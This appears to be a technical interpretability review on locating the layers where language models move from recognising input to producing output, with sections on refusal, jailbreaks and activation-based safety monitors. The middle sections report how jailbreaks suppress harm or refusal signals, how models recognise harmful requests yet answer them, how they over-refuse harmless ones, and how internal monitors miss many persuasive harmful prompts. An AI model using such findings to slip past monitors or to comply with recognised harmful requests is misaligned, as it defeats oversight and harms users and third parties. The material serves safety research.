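|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

Post-training strengthened refusal writing in every pair, so that result is solid. The share of writing in the last quarter of the network rose in only two pairs. This shift seems to depend on the chat format, so the last quarter can't be treated as the general location of the output side.

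### Refusal during written reasoning

Weng and colleagues sampled six Qwen models at several points as they reasoned in writing before replying. The harmfulness of a request stayed readable at every point, though less clearly in the middle of the reasoning than at either end. Net MLP writing was low a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the first word of the answer. With reasoning switched off, it was 13.94 at the same point, so the jump doesn't depend on the reasoning.

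The choice of words could affect these results. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along 11 refusal directions and found that the most common kind of refusal varied with the direction. Some refusals, for example, cite the model's inability to act. A fixed list of tokens will detect some kinds of refusal better than others. Weng and colleagues repeated their analysis with three other lists, two of which they compiled from the models' replies. The jump at the start of the answer appeared with every list, and MLPs wrote more than attention in 11 of 12 combinations of model and list.

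However, all four lists consist of words that typically open a reply. A model in the middle of its reasoning is unlikely to predict "Sorry" as the next token, even if it is already certain to refuse. The jump may therefore show where the model can put a refusal into words, rather than where the refusal becomes fixed. An investigator could find where it becomes fixed by cutting the reasoning off at different places and making the model reply, as Okcu and colleagues did in the grid world.

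### Restoring the later MLPs

To test whether the recognition signal acts through the MLPs, Weng and colleagues combined two interventions:

1. Run the model on a harmful prompt and save what attention adds in the layers where the harmfulness probe works best.
2. Run it on a matched harmless prompt, replace what attention adds in those layers with the saved vectors, and measure the change in the final refusal evidence.
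3. Repeat step 2, but also reset selected later MLPs to what they add in a normal run on the harmless prompt.

If *S* is the final refusal evidence, the total effect splits exactly into a part that the reset removes and a part that remains:

$$S_{\mathrm{patched}} - S_{\mathrm{clean}} = (S_{\mathrm{patched}} - S_{\mathrm{reset}}) + (S_{\mathrm{reset}} - S_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

The table shows the results with reasoning switched off. The last column counts refusals among 100 harmless requests in the normal run, after the attention change, and after the reset.

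| Model | Removed by resetting the selected MLPs | Removed by resetting random later MLPs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 49% | 11, 24, 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 30% | 11, 39, 14 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82% | 74% | 14, 58, 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | Not tested | 29, 29, 31 |

In three of the four models, the attention change affects refusals mostly through later MLPs, and resetting those MLPs brings refusals nearly back to normal. Qwen3.5-9B is the exception. On separate prompts, resetting the MLPs removed more of the effect than resetting attention in the same layers. Which MLPs are reset matters less, especially in Gemma, where resetting a random set worked almost as well. With reasoning switched on, the attention change hardly affected refusals in any of the three models tested, perhaps because the models could still use the reasoning they had already written.

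The recognition layers and the writing layers aren't always separate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the recognition layers were 11 to 13 and the writing layers 14 to 18, but in Qwen2.5-7B the writing layers, 14 to 25, included both recognition layers, 18 and 19. In Qwen3-14B, both groups were in the last two layers. The order also partly reflects the selection rule, which was to look for the earliest sustained refusal writing after the recognition layers. The interventions are stronger evidence for a division of labour between attention and MLPs than for a boundary between early and late layers.

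### Requests that a model recognises and still answers

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. In *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts received a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 had classified them as harmful. The study used versions of Llama-3-8B that skip some layers to save computation. One of them gave harmful answers to 41.67% of the prompts in a standard test set, compared with 8.33% for the ordinary model, so the share of prompts that are recognised as harmful but still get a harmful answer is probably lower when every layer runs.

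Li and Harris also changed whether a single later layer ran, which switched the reply between refusal and compliance in seven cases and left 170 refusals unchanged. A later layer can therefore determine the response after the request's harmfulness has become readable, but one layer rarely does so alone.

In another example, they replaced the layer-16 vector at the end of a request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws with the vector from a harmful version of the request. The model began by saying that it could not provide tutorials, but then outlined how to repair the flaws. A random vector of the same length did not produce this opening. This is only one example, but it shows that a model can begin with the wording of a refusal and still carry out the original task.

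Jailbreaks differ in which signal they weaken. Zhao and colleagues found that some reduce the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful, and Chua and colleagues found others that mainly suppress the harm signal. In the second case, the model often comes to represent the content as harmful while writing the reply, after it has begun to comply. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate the harm and refusal directions together, both in the prompt and in the reply. The average success rate of the attacks they tested fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

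If failures can occur at either step, a safeguard should benefit from measuring both. Weng and colleagues built one that uses the recognition and writing scores from before the reply begins to add a reminder to be careful, to be helpful, or both. With this safeguard, the rate of harmful answers fell from 96% to 35% among requests that had previously led to them, and the refusal rate fell from 89% to 56% among harmless requests that the models had previously refused. The average error over three groups of requests was 38.1% with recognition scores alone, 35.0% with writing scores alone, and 30.3% with both. The advantage of using both shrank to about two percentage points when each score was a single average over its layers.

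### What a monitor can learn from the inside

A monitor that reads whether a model has internally recognised a request as harmful could in principle catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, provide some support for reading intermediate layers. They studied records of AI agents using software tools, in which an action can be unsafe even though no message looks harmful. Their test pairs had identical messages and actions and differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called. The outputs of three guard models, which are separate models trained to label content as safe or unsafe, were no better than chance. Yet a direction inside the guards ranked the unsafe record higher in up to 94% of pairs. The signal peaked in intermediate layers and declined towards the last one, where a guard produces its label.

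Over six sets of agent records, a linear probe on a frozen language model scored 80.7 on average, compared with 62.3 for the best guard (100 is perfect). When Jiao and Anderson left each set out of training and tested on it, the probe scored 62.6 and the best guard 61.1, so a good deal of what the probe had learned was specific to its training data. More elaborate readouts reached 65.7 in the same test.

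Mishra and colleagues asked whether a monitor adds anything to the refusals that the model already makes. They tested 38 ways of reading harm from activations in 15 models. Many used Latent Guard, the monitor that Zhao and colleagues had built, which checks whether a prompt's vectors are closer to the average for harmful or for harmless prompts. A harm score may reflect a judgement of the request or the model's own plan to refuse, and the two usually agree. To separate them, Mishra and colleagues took prompts that one model refused and another answered. If π<sub>*AB*</sub> is the probability that model *A*'s score ranks a prompt that *A* refused above one that it answered, their measure is

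$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

Suppose both scores measure only the prompt, and so rank the prompts in the same order. *B* answered every prompt that *A* refused, so if π<sub>*AB*</sub> is 0.7, π<sub>*BA*</sub> must be 0.3, and Π is zero. If each score perfectly followed its own model's refusals, Π would be 1.

Latent Guard had a Π of 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply. At the later position, the early layers were also nearly independent of the model's decision. The dependence began to rise at a relative depth of 0.4 to 0.5 and was strongest in the last layers. The rise began before the last quarter of the network, where most of the refusal writing appears under the logit lens, so here too the depth at which refusal appears depends on the measure.

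One harmless request shows the difference between the two positions. It asks for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay:

| Model | Reply | Monitor at the end of the instruction | Monitor just before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Answers | Flags the request | Doesn't flag it |
| Gemma-3-12B | Refuses | Doesn't flag it | Flags the request |

In both models, the later monitor followed the reply, including Gemma's mistaken refusal.

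For the main comparison, Mishra and colleagues reworded harmful requests to look harmless and harmless ones to look harmful. The models refused a median of 4.5% of the harmless prompts. Each monitor's threshold was then set to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused:

| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard at the end of the instruction | 23% |
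| Latent Guard just before the reply | 44% |
| Linear probe at the end of the instruction | 31% |
| Word counts, without the model | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model | 40% |

Monitors that read the model's recognition of a harmful request caught no more than its refusals did. Monitoring just before the reply worked better, but the result depended strongly on the model's decision, and much of the gain may come from how the study counted refusals. It searched replies for set phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. An audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. The monitor does catch some real failures, but mostly near-refusals. Mishra and colleagues read the openings of 12 replies that only the monitor had flagged. Three or four complied outright, and most of the others hedged, softened the request or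 refused in different words.

The advantage of a linear probe at the later position over the refusals fell from 8.2 percentage points when it was trained on 100 examples per class to −2.5 points with 2,000. This supports the same interpretation, because more examples labelled for harm should have improved the probe if that position held a separate judgement of harm.

The one exception came when the only harmless prompts were ordinary requests with alarming words. Probes trained on 2,000 examples per class then caught about 50 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the models refused. But at that threshold, the linear probe at the end of the instruction also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, whereas the models had refused only 4% of such requests.

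These results are compatible with those of Jiao and Anderson, who compared their probe with guard models rather than with an agent's own refusals. But they imply that a probe placed early enough to be independent of the model's decision may do no better than a classifier that reads only the text, while one placed late enough to do better tends to make the same mistakes as the model. The study included 750 harmful requests with a persuasive justification. Llama-3-8B answered 366 of these, and Qwen3-8B answered 568, without a flag from Latent Guard at either position or from Llama Guard 3.

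## Locating the boundary in a given model, step by step

In the refusal experiments, the apparent boundary depended on the token position, the prompts and the measure. The same is true of other behaviours, so an investigator should choose all three before looking for the boundary layer. The steps below follow that order. The running example is the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B naming the country a city is in. Some choices also depend on whether the aim is to read what the model has recognised, steer the model, edit a fact or diagnose a failure.

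### 1. State the behaviour and the token positions

A usable question specifies an input property, an output and the token positions to examine. For example, for a prompt that asks which country Lyon is in, one could ask at which layers the model goes from representing the city's country to determining the word "France". The positions to examine are the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt.

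Patching at the wrong position can miss an effect completely. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests whether Gemma-3 models prepare a rhyme in advance. Patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme at every model size from one billion parameters up, but patching the line break after it had no effect in any model below 27 billion.

Reading what a model has recognised starts at the last token of the relevant phrase, which is also the usual place to edit a fact. Steering uses the positions where the model generates its answer. A diagnosis needs both, because it tests whether information at that last token reaches the answer positions.

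The prompt should have one predictable next token, because a lens can then follow a single word. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) watched 13 philosophy graduate students use the logit lens. The students had little trouble writing single prompts, but struggled to design experiments that supported a general conclusion.

### 2. Vary recognition and response independently

If every prompt asks for the country, representing "France" and preparing to say "France" look the same. Asking for the continent in half of the prompts separates them. Suppose that the original prompt asks for the country of Lyon, and the experimenter copies activations from a prompt that asks for the continent of Osaka. The answer then shows what the copied activations carried:

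| What the copied activations changed | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | France |
| Only the question | Europe |
| Only the city | Japan |
| Both, or the finished answer | Asia |

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this kind of design on Gemma-2-2B, with questions about a city's country, continent and language.

Recording all the possible answers matters because the two variables can change at different depths. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied the last position's vector between translation prompts that differed in both the concept and the output language. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the copied vector changed only the language from about layer 12, and the concept as well from about layer 16. A test that recorded only whether the original answer survived would have detected the change at layer 12 and missed the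 one at layer 16. Dumas and colleagues note that a study of factual recall found the opposite order.

*MIB* discards every prompt that the model answers wrongly. This suits a search for a working mechanism, but diagnosing a failure requires keeping those prompts and pairing each with a similar one that the model answers correctly.

### 3. Run a lens against the input and the output

At each position, we record the last layer where the lens returns the current word and the first layer where it returns the word the model ends up favouring. A single crossover depth would not show the gap between these two layers.

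In the Fourier transform passage that Lys and colleagues decoded, the current word disappeared between layers 7 and 21. At five of the seven positions, the word that the lens still returned in the last layers appeared between layers 18 and 21. This is one short passage, but it suggests that the start of the output side may be easier to locate than the end of the input side.

In the country example, the lens should also track "France" at the last token of "Lyon", because the model can stop representing the city's name while keeping the country. The Jacobian lens is best suited to finding such intermediate concepts. For steering, the tuned lens gives a cautious upper limit because it tends to detect predictions early. The logit lens is suited to displaying a prediction that the model has already put into output form.

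### 4. Probe both variables, with controls

You can train one probe for the country and another for the question at every layer, then test the country probe on cities it wasn't trained on, in prompts that ask for the continent. If it works only when the country is the answer, it probably detects the upcoming answer rather than the recognised city.

Shuffled labels and a classifier that sees only the text are the minimum controls. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used two others, in a task where a model reads about objects moving between boxes. First, they trained a probe for whether the text mentioned an object. Second, they also scored the probes only on objects that the text mentioned, because a box held at most three of 100 possible objects and a probe that always answered "not in this box" would be right at least 97% of the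 time. In CodeLlama-13B, a probe for the contents of the box in question still reached nearly 0.9, against about 0.5 for chance. A probe for the location of every object stayed below 0.3, against about 0.12 for chance.

A monitor needs a layer where the probe stays accurate on new kinds of prompt, even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. For steering and editing, the probe's best layer is only a first guess. When diagnosing errors, it helps to compare the probe's accuracy on prompts the model answers correctly with its accuracy on prompts the model gets wrong. If the probe is equally accurate on both, the error probably arises after recognition, which the next step can test.

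### 5. Intervene at every depth

The clearest interventions use prompts that differ in one token. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put either "Yes" or "No" into a conversation as the model's first answer, then measured how this changed its answer to a second question about the same subject. The size of the change is κ, the difference in the log-odds of "yes". The next step was to copy the "Yes" vector into the "No" conversation at one layer at a time. If the copy at layer *l* produces a change of κ̃(*l*), the share of the effect that it reproduces over all question pairs *i* is

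$$s(l) = \frac{\sum_i \kappa_i\,\tilde{\kappa}_i(l)}{\sum_i \kappa_i^2}$$

If two pairs have normal effects of 2 and 4, and copying at some layer produces effects of 1 and 2, the share is (2 + 8)/(4 + 16), or 0.5.

The share starts at 1 and falls once later positions have read the information they use from the first answer. Armstrong reports the range from the last tested layer with a share of at least 0.9 to the first layer after it with a share of at most 0.1. In Qwen models, the share stayed near 1 until 35–65% of the way through the network and then fell steeply. In Gemma-2 9B and 27B and the Llama and Mistral models, it began to fall at 15–30% and declined gradually.

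Some results are known in advance and can test the code. Copying the embedding of the changed token must reproduce the whole effect, and Armstrong got shares of 0.996 to 1.011. Replacing an activation with itself must change nothing. Copying the whole vector at the last layer and last position must produce the other prompt's answer, so success there is not evidence about where the model determines it. A recovered share above 1 can reveal a fault but doesn't prove one. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) traced one such share to software that captured and inserted activations in different ways, but Armstrong found a share of 1.35 in the middle of one Qwen model after the exact checks had succeeded.

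Layers chosen because they worked well on a set of prompts will look better on those prompts than they really are, so they need to be tested on different ones. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) used 128 questions to choose its layers and 512 others to test them, with random changes of equal size as a control.

Running the sweep at both positions also helps, because a fall at one position matched by a rise at the other is stronger evidence that information has moved than either curve alone. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) ran both sweeps on reasoning models and found that the effect of patching a decisive word in the reasoning faded in about the same layers where patching the final answer tokens began to work.

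What to change depends on the purpose:

- To diagnose a failure, copy activations from a prompt that the model answers correctly into a similar one that it gets wrong. The layers and positions where this repairs the answer show where the missing information would have made a difference.
- To steer, begin with features that have a measurable effect on the output. In the two Gemma-2 models in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, dropping features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and added about 0.4 concept words per text. A low threshold therefore gives much of the benefit.
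- To remove a behaviour, intervene over the whole range and check for side effects. Armstrong removed one direction from every layer in the range, which left at most 15% of the effect in the instruction-tuned models. In Gemma-2-27B, however, this raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, by 1,440%. Leaving the first token unchanged reduced the increase to 10%.
- To edit a fact, try the edit itself at several depths. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, compared eight ranges of layers in Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 facts each and used layers 3 to 10.

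### 6. Report a range and its spread

A complete result includes the measure, the positions, the range of layers and how much the range varies over tokens and prompts. Resampling whole groups of related prompts gives an estimate of that variation. Ten prompts about Lyon are not independent, so they should enter or leave the sample together. *Where's the Plan?* uses this method, known as a cluster bootstrap. For the line break in the largest Gemma-3 model, it reports a peak effect of 0.63 at layer 33, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.78.

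The range may also have no end. In the final layers of Llama-3.1-70B, about 18% of the effect that Armstrong studied still depended on the first answer's vector. In such a case, it is accurate to report that the share never fell to 0.1.

For steering or editing, the spread matters more than the midpoint. A wide range is acceptable for a monitor if its probe works throughout that range.

### What the published figures say about Gemma-2-2B

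Nobody seems to have run all six steps on this model, but several studies have covered parts of them. These studies used different text, and their layer numbers can differ by one because Lys and colleagues count the embedding as layer 0.

| Measure | Text | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, average | 1,000 Wikipedia sequences | Current word more common until about layer 17 (0.65) | Next word more common afterwards |
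| Logit lens, single tokens | Seven positions in one passage | Current word gone by layer 7 to 21 | Late word arrives at layer 18 to 21 at five positions |
| Input and output scores | 100 features per layer | Input features up to about layer 13 (0.50) | Output features from about layer 17 (0.66) |
| Features lost when an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome | One prompt, with a similar pattern for two other facts | | Layers 15 to 25 at the last position |
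| Swapping a city's country | Questions about cities | | Works well at layers 18 and 19 |

Together, the lens and the feature scores suggest a change between about layers 13 and 21, with a midpoint near layer 17. They agree that the change is gradual, but both depend on the unembedding.

The edit gives some separate support. Friedman and Song compared the features active before and after the edit and found that those connected with the old answer were concentrated in layers 15 to 25. New features appeared at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" in layers 7 to 10. These new features are weaker evidence of where the model normally stores the fact, because the edit itself changed layers 3 to 10.

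The country swap, however, suggests that information about the city still influences the output after layer 17. *MIB* trained a method to find the part of the vector that carries the country, and copied only that part. The swap worked well at layers 18 and 19 when the source prompt asked about something different, so it can't just have carried over a finished answer. The evidence is not strong, because the best layer scored 67% over both kinds of source prompt. An intervention that did nothing would have scored about 50%, since half of the answers were supposed to stay the same.

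The main missing evidence is an intervention on the same model and text as the lens measurements. The output score involves an intervention, but only on the prompt "In my experience,". *MIB* uses the same model with other prompts, and Armstrong tested only larger Gemma-2 models. Lys and colleagues also don't report results from an untrained Gemma for comparison.

A direct test could use the same Wikipedia sequences. The experimenter would replace a word such as "chord" with "scale", copy the vector at that position one layer at a time, and measure the effect on the prediction there and on later ones. If layer 17 is a functional boundary, the effect on later predictions should drop steeply near it. Judging by the larger Gemma-2 models, however, the decline may be slower and start earlier, between about layers 4 and 8 of a 26-layer model if the same proportions hold. Friedman and Song ran each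 of their experiments on a single graphics card, so limited computing power shouldn't prevent this test.

Until someone runs it, the figures are good enough for choosing starting points. For a monitor, a reasonable place to start is the layers up to about 13, where features still mainly record the input. Steering can start with output features from layer 17 onwards, and fact editing with layers 3 to 10 at the last token of the subject.

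### Signs of a false boundary

A boundary can come from the method rather than the model. These are the main warning signs:

| Sign | Check |
|---|---|
| The layer moves when the lens changes | Repeat with the logit lens and a tuned lens, and report the gap as uncertainty |
| An untrained model shows the same curve | Run the same architecture with random weights |
| The rule has to return a layer | Report the size of the change, and apply the rule to a curve that rises steadily |
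| The change disappears without averaging | Plot individual tokens before the average |
| An intervention at that layer changes nothing | Repeat it at other layers and positions, including one that must respond |
| The result depends on how prompts are paired | Repeat with pairs in which the two variables are unrelated |

It is easy to forget to check the untrained model, where the result isn't always zero. Armstrong used the similarity between two questions' vectors to predict how strongly one answer would affect the other. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.85 in trained models. With random weights, it was between −0.13 and 0.13 in 10 of 12 models, but −0.31 and 0.19 in the other two.

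Unlike the rule for the hard decision layer, Armstrong's thresholds can fail to return a layer, as they did in Llama-3.1-70B.

Layer 17 in Gemma-2-2B does badly on the averaging check because no position in the Fourier transform passage went directly from its current word to a late word at that layer.

An intervention that has no effect is the hardest result to interpret. It may come too late, after the model has used the information, or too early, before the information has reached that position. Dumas and colleagues found that up to layer 11 they could replace the last position's vector with one from a nonsense prompt in the same format, and the model still translated correctly. Those layers did hold information the model needed, because a vector from a prompt without any examples began to impair translation at layer 4. The nonsense prompt had supplied the same information about the format.

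Sometimes a model's design guarantees a null result. In Gemma-4-E4B, the last 18 of the 42 layers reuse attention data computed in earlier layers. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* points out that nothing reads the vectors at earlier positions from layer 23 onwards. Patching them there can't change the answer, whatever they contain.

Badly paired prompts can produce the opposite error, in which an intervention only seems to work. *MIB* looked for the carried 1 in sums such as 57 + 66. When the paired sums differed only in whether there was a carry, patching the middle layers of a Llama model seemed to locate it. But in those pairs the carry also determined the tens digit of the answer. With randomly paired sums the effect vanished, so the patch had probably moved part of the answer rather than the carry.
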